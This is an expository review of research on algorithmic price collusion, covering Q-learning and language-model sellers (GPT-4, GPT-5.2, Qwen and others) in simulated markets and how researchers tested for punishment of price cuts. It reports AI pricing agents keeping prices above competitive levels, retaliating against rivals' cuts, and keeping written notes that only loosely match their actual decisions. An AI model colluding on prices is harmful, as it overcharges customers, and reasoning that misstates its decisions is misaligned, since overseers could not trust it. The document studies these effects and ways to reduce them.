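The generators can't see each other's bids, but deviations are easy to notice in the simulation because demand, costs and line limits never change within a market. Once the agents stop experimenting, an unexpected price must come from a change in someone's bid. In a real power market, hourly changes in demand and wind output could hide deviations, as noise traders do in the Kyle model, but the markups caused by congested transmission lines would remain.

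The number of agents also affects how well punishment works. If a trader with only one rival can rule out noise, it knows that the rival deviated. In a market with four generators, a punishment based on prices also hurts those that kept to the pattern, and each generator would rather let others bear the cost of punishing. One generator stayed out of the punishment in the market with medium cost differences, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it could rely on the other two to punish.

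## Language models that set prices

Few firms would wait more than a million periods for a Q-learning program to learn one market, and the program has to learn again when the market or the rival changes. Large language models reduce both problems because they are already trained on vast amounts of text and respond to written instructions, so a firm can assign one to almost any product by describing the task in plain words. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

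Fish and colleagues' study, last revised in August 2026, put language models into the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The main runs, from December 2023 and January 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Fish and colleagues chose it after testing five models in a market with no rival, where only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. This test matters because a model that can't price well alone might charge too much in competition by mistake.

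### One period of the experiment

The model retains no memory between calls, so each seller's agent gets a new prompt every period. The prompt contains a general instruction, the cost of a unit and a price above which no customer would buy. It also lists the agent's price, sales and profit and the rival's price for each of the last 100 periods. It includes two short files, called plans and insights, that the agent wrote in the previous period.

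The agent writes down its observations, replaces the contents of both files and gives a price. The rival's agent does the same separately, and the demand formula then determines how much each sells. Fish and colleagues scaled demand to 100 customers, so each seller earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. In tests with a single seller, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both after every period.

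One example in the paper, from a run with a slightly different instruction, shows how quickly the agents can adjust. In the first period, one seller charged 1.50 and the other 3.75. By the ninth, both charged 1.80, although prices were still drifting down. The first agent planned to stay slightly below its rival's price, and had written a warning against very low prices in its insights file. Each seller earned 32.7 in the ninth period. If one had charged about 1.61 while the other charged 1.80, it would have earned 36.4.

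The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the rival was also a program. Their instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. Each run lasted 300 periods, which would take less than two weeks if the agents set one price per hour.

### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and colleagues compared two instructions in 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first, called the profit wording here, added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second, called the undercutting wording, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

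Over the last 50 periods, both wordings led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Sellers given the undercutting wording charged 1.69 on average, a price index of 0.48, and their average profit corresponds to a profit index of 0.55. Sellers given the profit wording charged substantially more, in some runs more than a monopolist would, and their profits were close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion in a broad sense that depends only on the outcome.

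The extra sentence about undercutting seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. It did not teach them anything new, since agents with either wording answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials when the researchers asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more.

Such effects are hard to predict. A third instruction added to the undercutting wording that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685, even though impatience should make a cartel harder to sustain. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. But the instruction didn't specify how much better earlier profit was, and in this market even a seller that values next period's profit at half of today's has reason to collude.

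*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructing sellers to pursue long-term or short-term goals affected prices when the sellers used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Prices ended up about 22% above the competitive level when both sellers had long-term goals, and almost exactly at that level when both had short-term ones. The paper also reports that sellers using GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

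The wording of instructions also affected bidding in auctions. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 bidders compete in first-price auctions for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have pushed bids up to the full value. On average, bidders told that lower bids bring higher profits earned 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

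### Notes about price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues first examined the 88,419 sentences in the agents' written plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war. The researchers used a language model to convert each of these into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared it with reference sentences about avoiding or starting a price war. Of the 239, 221 were closer in meaning to the sentences about avoiding one. Such sentences made up about 0.3% of plans under the profit wording and 0.2% under the undercutting wording.

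The difference fits the theory that sellers avoid cutting prices because they fear retaliation. But a correlation between wordings can't show that these sentences affected prices, and most plans contained no such sentences. Written plans are also an imperfect guide to an agent's decisions. For example, plans written under the profit wording discussed reducing production costs much more often, although the agents had no way to do so.

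In the second test, Fish and colleagues examined causation. They returned to periods 2 to 13 of each finished run, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. They used three different sentences, for a total of 3,024 trials. The new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original prices, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting wording and 0.020 with the profit wording.

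Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself. But when the researchers implanted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentences mattered. This is good evidence that what an agent writes to itself influences its next price.

The test is weaker evidence that fear of retaliation is the reason. All three sentences about price wars also included direct advice about the agent's own price, such as avoiding drastic drops, and an agent could follow that advice without considering its rival. The test also covers only the early periods and only the next price, so it can't show whether a rival would have punished a cut.

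### Following the rival's price

The third piece of evidence is a regression, which estimates how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the period before. For the profit wording, Fish and colleagues obtained

price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price

The constant differs for each seller in each run. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower than usual, the seller's next price was about 0.01 lower, and the effect faded over several periods. Under the undercutting wording, the two coefficients were only 0.280 and 0.022. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with stronger rewards and punishments under the wording with higher prices.

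But sellers also follow each other's prices under ordinary competition. Tran and Yu calculate that in this market, a seller that cares only about current profit would respond to a rival's price cut with a cut 0.29 to 0.44 times as large. The GPT-4 sellers' coefficient of 0.103 is well below that range, so they responded less than sellers with no interest in punishing rivals would.

The response also looks too weak to deter price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.61 for a single period, gaining about 3.7. If the rival responds as the regression predicts, its price drops by about 0.02 and then recovers, which costs the first seller about 2.0 in total, so the cut would still be profitable. This calculation assumes that agents respond to a large cut in the same proportion as to the small price movements in the data, but they might react more sharply. Forcing a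 price cut would test this directly, and Tran and Yu later did this with newer models in the same set-up.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and casts further doubt on the link between stronger responses and higher prices. The profit wording again led to higher prices, but this time the coefficient on the rival's last price was smaller under that wording (0.077 compared with 0.165).

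### Newer models

Fish and colleagues varied the GPT-4 experiment by adding random swings in demand, making one product better than the other, and giving each seller a differently worded prompt. Prices stayed above the competitive level each time. When the prompts differed, the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. This was a mild test of diversity, since both sellers still used GPT-4.

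Two experiments have tested whether newer models behave the same way. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with GPT-5.2 set to a high level of reasoning. OpenAI had released the model two months earlier. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. The table compares these results with the earlier ones, all from the same logit market.

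| Model | Wording | Runs | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Profit | 21 | Above 0.48, and above 1 in some runs |
| GPT-4 | Undercutting | 21 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | Profit | 21 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Profit | 7 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Undercutting | 7 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Profit | 5 | 0.92 to 1.01 |

GPT-4 is therefore not the only model that sets high prices, but high prices aren't universal. With the undercutting wording, DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers charged less than the competitive price on average. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by the same team and two co-authors, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that they varied in how collusive they were.

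Garra also tested two ways to lower prices. Warning the agents in the prompt that the market was being monitored lowered the price index under the profit wording from 0.57 to 0.24. Subtracting expected damages for overcharging from the profits shown to the agents lowered it to 0.08, although the agents didn't know the formula. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs, but they suggest that reducing the profit from high prices works better than a warning.

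### Prices too high for a cartel

A cartel has no reason to charge more than the monopoly price, because its members would earn less. If both sellers in this market charged 2.35, each would earn the same profit as at the competitive price of 1.47. A price index can therefore make sellers look like a successful cartel when overpricing is reducing their profits.

This seems to have happened with GPT-5.2. Its average price of 1.79 suggests considerable success, but its average profit of 27.2 gives a profit index of only 0.43. If 70% of the runs had ended at the monopoly price and 30% at the competitive price, the average price would have been the same, but the average profit would have been about 30.3. Some sellers must therefore have priced outside the range between those two prices or far apart from each other. The median price of 1.72 and median profit of 29.2 also suggest that a few very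 high prices raised the average price.

Other studies found the same pattern. In eight sessions with GPT-5.2, Tran and Yu measured an average price index of 1.23 but a profit index of 0.27. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested cheap models from four providers in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the GPT model, prices drifted above the monopoly level and brought no collusive profit, whereas sellers in all-Claude or all-Gemini markets captured 72% to 79% of the monopoly gain. A seller charging more than the monopoly price could earn more by cutting its price even if its rivals matched the cut, unlike a member of a successful cartel.

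### What the agent can see

Bichler and colleagues changed the Gemini experiment one part at a time. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agent chose from a list of 21 prices or assigned probabilities to them. They also stayed there when the agent chose from the list and its history was shortened from 100 periods to five. But the price index fell by roughly half when the rival's price was hidden, and also when a summary of how each price had performed replaced the period-by-period history. The index fell to 0.13 when the researchers combined these last two changes, had the agent assign probabilities instead of choosing a single price, and let it decide only every 50 periods.

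About half of the price increase remained when agents couldn't see the rival's price, so direct retaliation probably doesn't explain all of it, though an agent may still notice that it is selling less. The other half is harder to interpret because hiding the rival's price makes punishment more difficult but also prevents an agent from copying a high price. Results varied widely between the five runs of each version, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

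The same researchers tested a model released in 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra, in a market with identical products. Each unit cost 0.10, customers would pay up to 0.36, and the cheapest seller served everyone, so competition should have kept prices close to cost. In two runs, one seller had the full history and the other had a summary. With reasoning switched off, both sellers charged 0.36 in almost every period. With medium reasoning, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.34 over the last 100 periods, but one seller took 96% of the profit. When both sellers had the full history and medium reasoning, that average was 0.29 and they split the profit almost evenly.

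Bichler and colleagues ran each of these versions only once. The prompt also included the most that any customer would pay, which in this market is the monopoly price, and this helped the agents find a high price. In the original experiment, the figure in the prompt was 2.34 times the monopoly price, so the GPT-4 sellers had to find a profitable price themselves.

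## What training teaches language-model sellers

In October 2026, Tran and Yu tested newer models with a forced price cut, which Fish and colleagues had not done with their GPT-4 sellers. They also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it more, and tested how these models responded to a rival's price cut.

### A price cut in a copy of the market

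Tran and Yu pause a running market and copy it, including both agents' histories and notes. In the copy, they lower one agent's price for one period, then let both versions continue. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the two versions use the same random numbers. Any later difference should come from the price cut.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the experimenters lower one price to 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, so its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0. A seller that maximizes only current profit usually has a response of about 0.4. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it clearly exceeds that level and the cut does not raise profit for the seller whose price was lowered.

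To check the method, the researchers also made copies without any price cut. Models running on the researchers' own machines gave identical answers in the two versions 94% to 98% of the time. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so only 23% to 45% of the time, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

The forced cut lasts one period, so the test would miss a seller that punishes only repeated cuts.

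### Agents that cannot collude and agents told to punish

For comparison, Tran and Yu ran the same markets with agents that have no reason to collude, such as those instructed or trained to maximise only current profit.

The researchers also multiplied all prices and costs by ten. Like a change of currency, this doesn't affect the sellers' incentives. Competitive sellers and cartels would both multiply their prices by ten, so the price index would stay the same. If the index moves, the sellers are probably following a rule tied to particular numbers.

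Finally, they checked that the test detects punishment when it occurs. They told Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price for a period. Its response to a cut was 1.72, compared with 1.30 for Q-learning sellers, and the cut lost money. The test was less reliable in the share-trading market when agents saw only the total order. Traders told to punish there reacted mostly to noise, and their response to a real deviation was too weak to detect.

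### Three training partners

Most of the training used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it priced far above the monopoly level, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model play eight sessions of 16 periods from the same starting point. It credits each price with that period's profit plus later profits, discounted by 10% per period, so the credit includes the effects of any retaliation. The model becomes more likely to choose prices that earned more than the average of the eight sessions and less likely to choose those that earned less.

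Tran and Yu trained the model against three partners. One was a copy of itself (self-play). Another played tit-for-tat, always charging what the model had charged in the previous period. The third, the cheater, charged the monopoly price but from the third period on cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. After training, they paired each model with a copy of itself and forced one to cut its price by 10%. The table shows the first run of each kind. The gain covers nine periods and is a share of one period's competitive profit.

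| Training partner | Price | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, whatever its rival did. This is close to the competitive markup of 0.47, but the model had not learned to compete in general. When Tran and Yu multiplied prices by ten, it still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. The forced price cut lost money only because prices were already nearly competitive, so an unprofitable cut isn't by itself evidence of punishment.

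When trained against tit-for-tat, the model learned that undercutting brings one good period followed by a worse one, so it kept its price high. Because tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, the model never learned to respond to a rival that does, or to deter rivals from undercutting it.

Against the cheater, the model learned to match price cuts, which is profitable for a reason unrelated to punishment. After charging 1.59, the cheater may well return to the monopoly price of 1.925 in the next period. If it does, the model earns 0.405 by undercutting it at 1.59, compared with 0.338 at the monopoly price. If the cheater charges 1.59 again, the model still earns more by charging 1.59 too.

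### The same price with and without a threat

The last two pairs in the table look the same to an outside observer. When both sellers charge 2.00, each serves a third of customers and earns 0.333 per period, about 1.5 times the competitive profit of 0.223. If one seller cuts its price to 1.80 while the other stays at 2.00, its share of customers rises to 53% and its profit to 0.421, a gain equal to 39% of one period's competitive profit.

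In the pair trained against tit-for-tat, the other seller doesn't react. The first seller returns to 2.00 and keeps the whole gain.

In the pair trained against the cheater, the other seller charges 1.80 in the next period. If the first seller has meanwhile returned to 2.00, it earns only 0.237. This loss is 43% of a period's competitive profit, or 41% after discounting, slightly more than the gain from the cut. Whether the cut is profitable overall depends on what the sellers do next. If they keep copying each other's last price, they take turns being the cheaper one. The first seller then gains 0.20 over nine periods, but would lose 0.18 if the exchange never ended.

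In four of the nine runs against the cheater, a 10% price cut lost money, though only slightly in two of them. In three others, the copies also held a price of 2.00, but the cut gained between 0.08 and 0.35. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

The count of four depends on the size of the cut. A cut of about 16%, the most profitable for a single period, lost money in all seven pairs that held high prices. Small cuts were profitable, partly because the price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price. If both sellers move to 1.90, each earns 0.337 instead of 0.333, so a small cut raises a seller's profit even when its rival matches it.

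These pairs therefore don't meet the strict definition of enforced collusion. But a 5% cut from 2.00 leaves the price close to the monopoly level, and the pairs did deter the larger cuts, which would have helped customers more.

The forced price cut reveals this difference, but prices and profits can't, and neither can a regression of one seller's price on the other's, because the prices hardly ever change. When Tran and Yu put one seller of each kind in the same market, both charged 2.00. The seller trained against tit-for-tat lost 0.49 when it cut its price, because its rival matched the cut, while the other seller gained 0.40 from cutting.

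These models learned to enforce high prices as an unintended by-product of learning to profit from a cheating rival. They did so when a model met a copy of itself, as it might if competing firms bought the same software. But this ability was fragile. In two of the seven pairs with high prices, average prices fell below the competitive level when Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten. Among larger Qwen models and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, three of nine pairs trained against the cheater enforced high prices.

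### The price war that was almost never tried

A seller that answered each of the cheater's price cuts with a price war would earn about 5% more over a 16-period session than one that matched the cuts. Tran and Yu had programmed the cheater to stop cheating for ten periods if the model started a price war, meaning that it responded to a cut with a price at least 0.10 below both the competitive price and the cheater's own. Each price war cost the model about 27% of one period's competitive profit.

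No language model learned to do this unaided, because training can't reinforce a response that the model hardly ever produces. In each of the nine runs, the model responded to price cuts about 40,000 times, and only 5 to 23 of those responses were price wars. Delayed rewards were not the obstacle. A price war early in a session would have earned the model more than matching the cut, by about one period's competitive profit, and the training method would have credited the price war with that gain.

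Models are more likely to discover price matching by chance than price wars, because the rival's last price appears in the prompt, whereas a model has to generate a price-war price itself. To test how readily the models copy numbers, Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt. Most of the trained models opened at exactly 1.34, and many stayed there, even though no rival had cut its price.

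Greater size did not make price wars common among four untrained Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, which tried one only twice in 31,543 answers. Q-learning sellers try every price on their list, and 49 of 50 learned to fight price wars when given 30 times as much experience as the language models. With about the same amount of experience as the language models, only one in 50 did.

Researchers have seen the same limit when training models to solve problems. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) notes that a model can improve only on attempts it has already made. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small test on 30 mathematics problems. Training made a model more reliable on its first try, but with 64 tries per problem, the untrained model solved more.

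Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with a price war, and updated the model as if it had chosen the price itself. In all four runs, the model learned to start price wars, which made up 30% to 58% of its own responses to a cut by the end. In the first run, the cheater cut its price about 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8. When the forced price wars took place but didn't count in the update, the model didn't learn to start them.

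What the model learned was often tied to the situations that the researchers had forced in training. When copies of the model met, they settled at a price of about 2.00, which the cheater had never charged. In three of the four runs, the copies only matched a 10% cut from that price, and the cut was profitable. One of these three models fought cuts only early in a session, apparently because the prompt showed the period number and training sessions had lasted 16 periods. In the fourth run, the copies did fight cuts from 2.00, and every cut that Tran and Yu tested lost money.

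Learning to fight could also destroy a cartel. In one run with fewer forced price wars, the copies slightly undercut each other until a price war broke out in all 40 sessions. The price fell to zero in 38 of them.

### Trading rules that mimic collusion

Tran and Yu ran the same kinds of test in the Kyle model of share trading, where traders in a cartel place smaller orders than competing traders would. In both cases, order size should grow in proportion to noise trading.

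Qwen3-8B, prompted but not trained, hardly adjusted its orders. The table shows orders per unit of the asset's value and an index of the two traders' total trading.

| Noise trading | Competitive order | Cartel order | Qwen3-8B's order | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard level | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| Twice the standard level | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

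The traders behaved almost the same way in the first market and the last, but they look recklessly competitive in the first and more restrained than a cartel in the last because the benchmarks changed.

Training in self-play could produce a similar habit. Qwen3-0.6B learned to place orders exactly equal to the asset's value. With twice the standard noise, these orders earned it 1.15 times the competitive profit, about what a cartel would earn. But it placed the same orders when it traded alone, and when it was forced to deviate, its copy didn't respond.

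A more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning switched on, followed a different rule. It traded almost optimally when alone and roughly halved its orders when it had a rival. Half of the lone trader's order happens to be what each trader in a two-member cartel would place. When Tran and Yu added a third trader, the model kept placing the same orders, although a cartel would have cut them further. GPT-5.5 placed almost exactly the competitive order in every case.

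Only two of 140 tests of traders with no instruction to punish showed a significant response to a deviation, about as many as chance would produce. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) warns that high prices in auctions with many buyers and sellers can't be cleanly attributed to collusion if language models trade above the competitive price even without cooperating.

### GPT-5.2 and the gap between words and actions

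Of nine prompted models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Tran and Yu gave it the instructions and written files from Fish and colleagues' experiment and ran eight sessions of 100 periods. Two sessions settled at cartel-like prices of about 1.81 and 1.87. Another settled at 2.56, well above the monopoly price, and two ended between 1.57 and 1.65. In a sixth session, the sellers' prices stayed far apart, and in the remaining two, prices were still falling at the end.

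GPT-5.2's average response to a rival's 10% cut was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximises only current profit. Many of its plans included an explicit rule to match a rival's cut in the next period. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of the cartel-like sessions with the same history and plans, but told the model to maximise only current profit. Its response fell to 0.40, close to the 0.37 benchmark. This is good evidence that the model matched cuts because of their effect on future profit, although the comparison is based on only four forced cuts in one session.

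It is less clear that the matching kept prices high. At a price of 1.81, a 10% cut gains 0.18 if the rival ignores it, gains nothing if the rival responds only to maximize its current profit, and loses 0.24 if the rival matches it for one period. An ordinary competitive response would therefore have been enough to remove the gain. In the tests, the cut lost money under both instructions.

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open-weight models did so in up to 16% of theirs but didn't retaliate when a rival cut its price. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, also found written reasoning to be an unreliable guide. Across nine models, how collusively a model priced did not correlate with how faithfully its reasoning described its decisions.

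The regressions that researchers use to look for punishment can also mislead. Tran and Yu told OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to maximise only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish a rival. Its price still depended on its rival's last price about twice as strongly as GPT-4's had in the original study.

### What other training might teach

Tran and Yu trained models of up to 4 billion parameters for about 100,000 periods, in two simple markets and mostly against scripted partners. Larger models, or models trained with other methods, might still learn to punish, and two other studies suggest that punishment can be learned.

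Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of small neural networks instead of language models. Each agent had to sell 100 shares within ten periods. Every sale pushes the price down, so competing agents rush to sell first, even though both would do better if they sold at an even pace. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly than competing agents would.

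When the researchers forced one agent to make a large first sale, the second agent sped up its own sales while the first still had shares left. In every run, this cost the first agent more than it had gained from the large sale. The second agent could have earned more from a milder response, so this was not its best reply.

These agents chose from a continuous range of trades, and Koulouris and Campajola checked that the agents had tried selling at competitive speeds during training. The market had almost no noise, so a deviation was easy to see. The agents learned through proximal policy optimisation. Tran and Yu's language models trained with the same method but failed to discover the price war, so the training algorithm alone doesn't explain the difference.

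Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under ordinary self-play training, every model they tried drifted towards defecting, which in a market would mean competing. They then used Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each training update for how the agent's actions affect its opponent's later choices. In most runs, the model learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. New agents that trained against it learned to cooperate, because they gained nothing by exploiting it.

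A pricing agent with that policy could enforce a cartel more reliably than the models that learned to match a cheater. But training with Advantage Alignment requires information about how well each action turned out for the opponent, which competing firms would not normally share.

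## Sellers with unequal algorithms

In most experiments so far, every seller ran the same software, so they usually shared the gains from high prices fairly evenly. Competing firms often differ in how fast they can reprice, what data they see and whose software they buy. These differences affect how high prices go and who profits from them. A cost advantage could also let one seller dominate, although collusion among Q-learning sellers reduced that advantage.

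### A faster seller

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, modelled two sellers that reprice at different speeds. In their example, goods cost nothing to supply, and each seller's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now suppose one seller can reprice instantly while the other has to keep its price for the whole period. The fast seller's most profitable price is always halfway between 1 and the slow seller's price. If the slow seller cuts its price by 0.10, the fast one cuts by 0.05, so the slow seller wins only half as many customers as it would from a rival with a fixed price. The slow seller expects this, so it has less reason to cut its price and does best by charging 1.50. The fast seller then charges 1.25.

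| Situation | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reprice at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast seller can also reprice halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Fast seller reprices instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| Cartel | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Both sellers earn more than under ordinary competition. If the fast seller can reprice instantly, it earns even more than it would in a cartel, because it undercuts the slow seller, which charges the cartel price.

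As in the earlier logit example with a slow and a fast seller, the fast seller responds with its most profitable price, not with a punishment. The slow seller does have to expect this response, which is reasonable when repricing is automatic because the software follows a rule that its owner seldom changes.

The slow seller has no reason to catch up. If it matched its rival's speed, both would return to a price of 1 and it would earn less. A speed advantage could therefore last even if faster software were free.

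Sellers with equally fast algorithms can also reach high prices in this model. If each commits to charging 1 plus a third of the rival's price, both end up at 1.50 and split the profit equally, and neither can gain by changing its rule.

### Five online retailers

Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from April 2018 to October 2019. The sellers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which they label A to E without revealing which is which. The last two columns of the table come from a model that compares the market under the retailers' actual timing with a hypothetical one in which all five set prices simultaneously.

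| Retailer | Can change prices | Price of identical products, compared with A | Modelled market share, simultaneous → actual timing | Modelled change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | | 28.2% → 31.4% | +22% |
| B | Within the hour, but more slowly than A | 7% higher | 31.4% → 27.5% | +6% |
| C | Once a day | 10% higher | 13.6% → 13.8% | +11% |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher | 12.1% → 12.4% | +5% |
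| E | Once a week | 33% higher | 14.7% → 15.0% | +4% |

The prices fit the theory, since faster retailers charged less for the same products. The fastest two also seemed to respond to slower rivals. In the three days after D could change its prices, A made 13% more price changes on products whose prices D had changed, and B made 34% more.

However, these responses took about two to three days, whereas the model assumes that fast retailers respond before slower ones have sold much. The price gaps could also have other causes. Brown and MacKay compared different pack sizes and found that shipping costs explained little of the gaps, but some retailers may have had more loyal customers.

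The gains in market share are less certain than the price gaps. Brown and MacKay did not observe any retailer gaining customers after becoming faster. They fitted their model to the observed prices, using Google searches to estimate sales. In the model, unequal speed raises average prices by about 5%, and all five retailers profit from it. Retailer A gains share mainly from B, even though B is the second fastest. B charges 10% more than it would if all the retailers set prices simultaneously.

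### Speed combined with a threat

The fast seller does punish its rival in a later model, from *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025). It commits for many periods to a rule under which it sets a target price for the rival and punishes the rival for charging anything else. The rival cares only about current profit, so an ordinary cartel with it would be impossible.

In the two-seller example, suppose the fast seller's software charges 1.34 as long as the slow seller charges 1.66, and otherwise charges whatever is most profitable at that moment. If the slow seller charges 1.66, it earns 1.129. Its best alternative is to charge 1.50, but the fast seller would then charge 1.25, and the slow seller would earn only 1.125. It therefore charges 1.66, and the fast seller earns 1.77, compared with 1.56 without the threat and 1.50 in a cartel.

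In some markets, customers fare worse under this kind of coercion than under a cartel. The rival doesn't need to know about the threat for it to work. Suppose the rival sees only its own prices and profits, and keeps moving its price in whichever direction seems more profitable. If the fast seller quickly follows each price cut, the rival wins few customers by cutting and concludes that its customers don't care much about price. In a revised version of the paper, Brown and MacKay simulated a rival that learns, and prices quickly reached the coercive outcome.

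This is a one-sided form of enforced collusion, because one seller enforces the high prices and takes most of the extra profit. So far the evidence for it comes from theory and simulation.

### Four inexpensive models in one market

Sellers can also differ in how they tend to set prices. Lee studied this with four language-model sellers in the logit market. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller used the cheapest model from one of four providers. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. Stronger models, or the same models with more reasoning, might behave differently.

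Every agent received the same instruction to maximise long-run profit, which did not mention undercutting or coordination. Each agent saw the results of the last 20 periods and the short notes it had written in the previous period. Lee tested 11 combinations of sellers. In four, all the sellers used the same model; in six, two sellers used one model and two used another; and in one, every seller used a different model. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results below cover the last 50 periods of each run.

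| Model used by all four sellers | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

In 14 of the GPT runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level, and in two they fell below cost. Gemini sellers overpriced less often. In four runs they stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit.

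The successful sellers did little to enforce high prices. After about 30 periods, Claude and Gemini sellers almost stopped changing their prices. When a rival newly undercut them, Claude sellers lowered their price in the next period only 18% of the time and Gemini sellers 22%. This is evidence against a strict punishment scheme. But the rates include undercuts as small as one cent, so they may not show how the sellers would respond to a large price cut.

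### What happened when the models were mixed

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit index was 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect varied from pair to pair:

| Models, two sellers each | Profit index | Average of the two single-model markets | Higher-earning model | Lower-earning model |
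|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | Claude, 0.95 | Gemini, 0.88 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | DeepSeek, 0.87 | Gemini, 0.59 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gemini, 0.52 | GPT, 0.17 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | DeepSeek, 0.39 | Claude, 0.27 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | Claude, 0.25 | GPT, −0.32 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | DeepSeek, 0.26 | GPT, −0.48 |

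All three pairs with Gemini earned more than the average of their single-model markets, and the other three earned less. Lee attributes this to Gemini's high opening price. Prices in these markets fell for roughly the first 30 periods and then stopped changing, so markets that opened at higher prices tended to end at higher prices. But Lee did not vary opening prices separately, so some other trait of Gemini could be responsible.

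GPT sellers kept adjusting their prices, and their rivals kept responding. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

With one seller of each model, the profit index was 0.02, compared with the single-model average of 0.40. This was the only effect of mixing models that remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixed markets, and it did so on only one of two tests. The differences between pairs are therefore suggestive at best.

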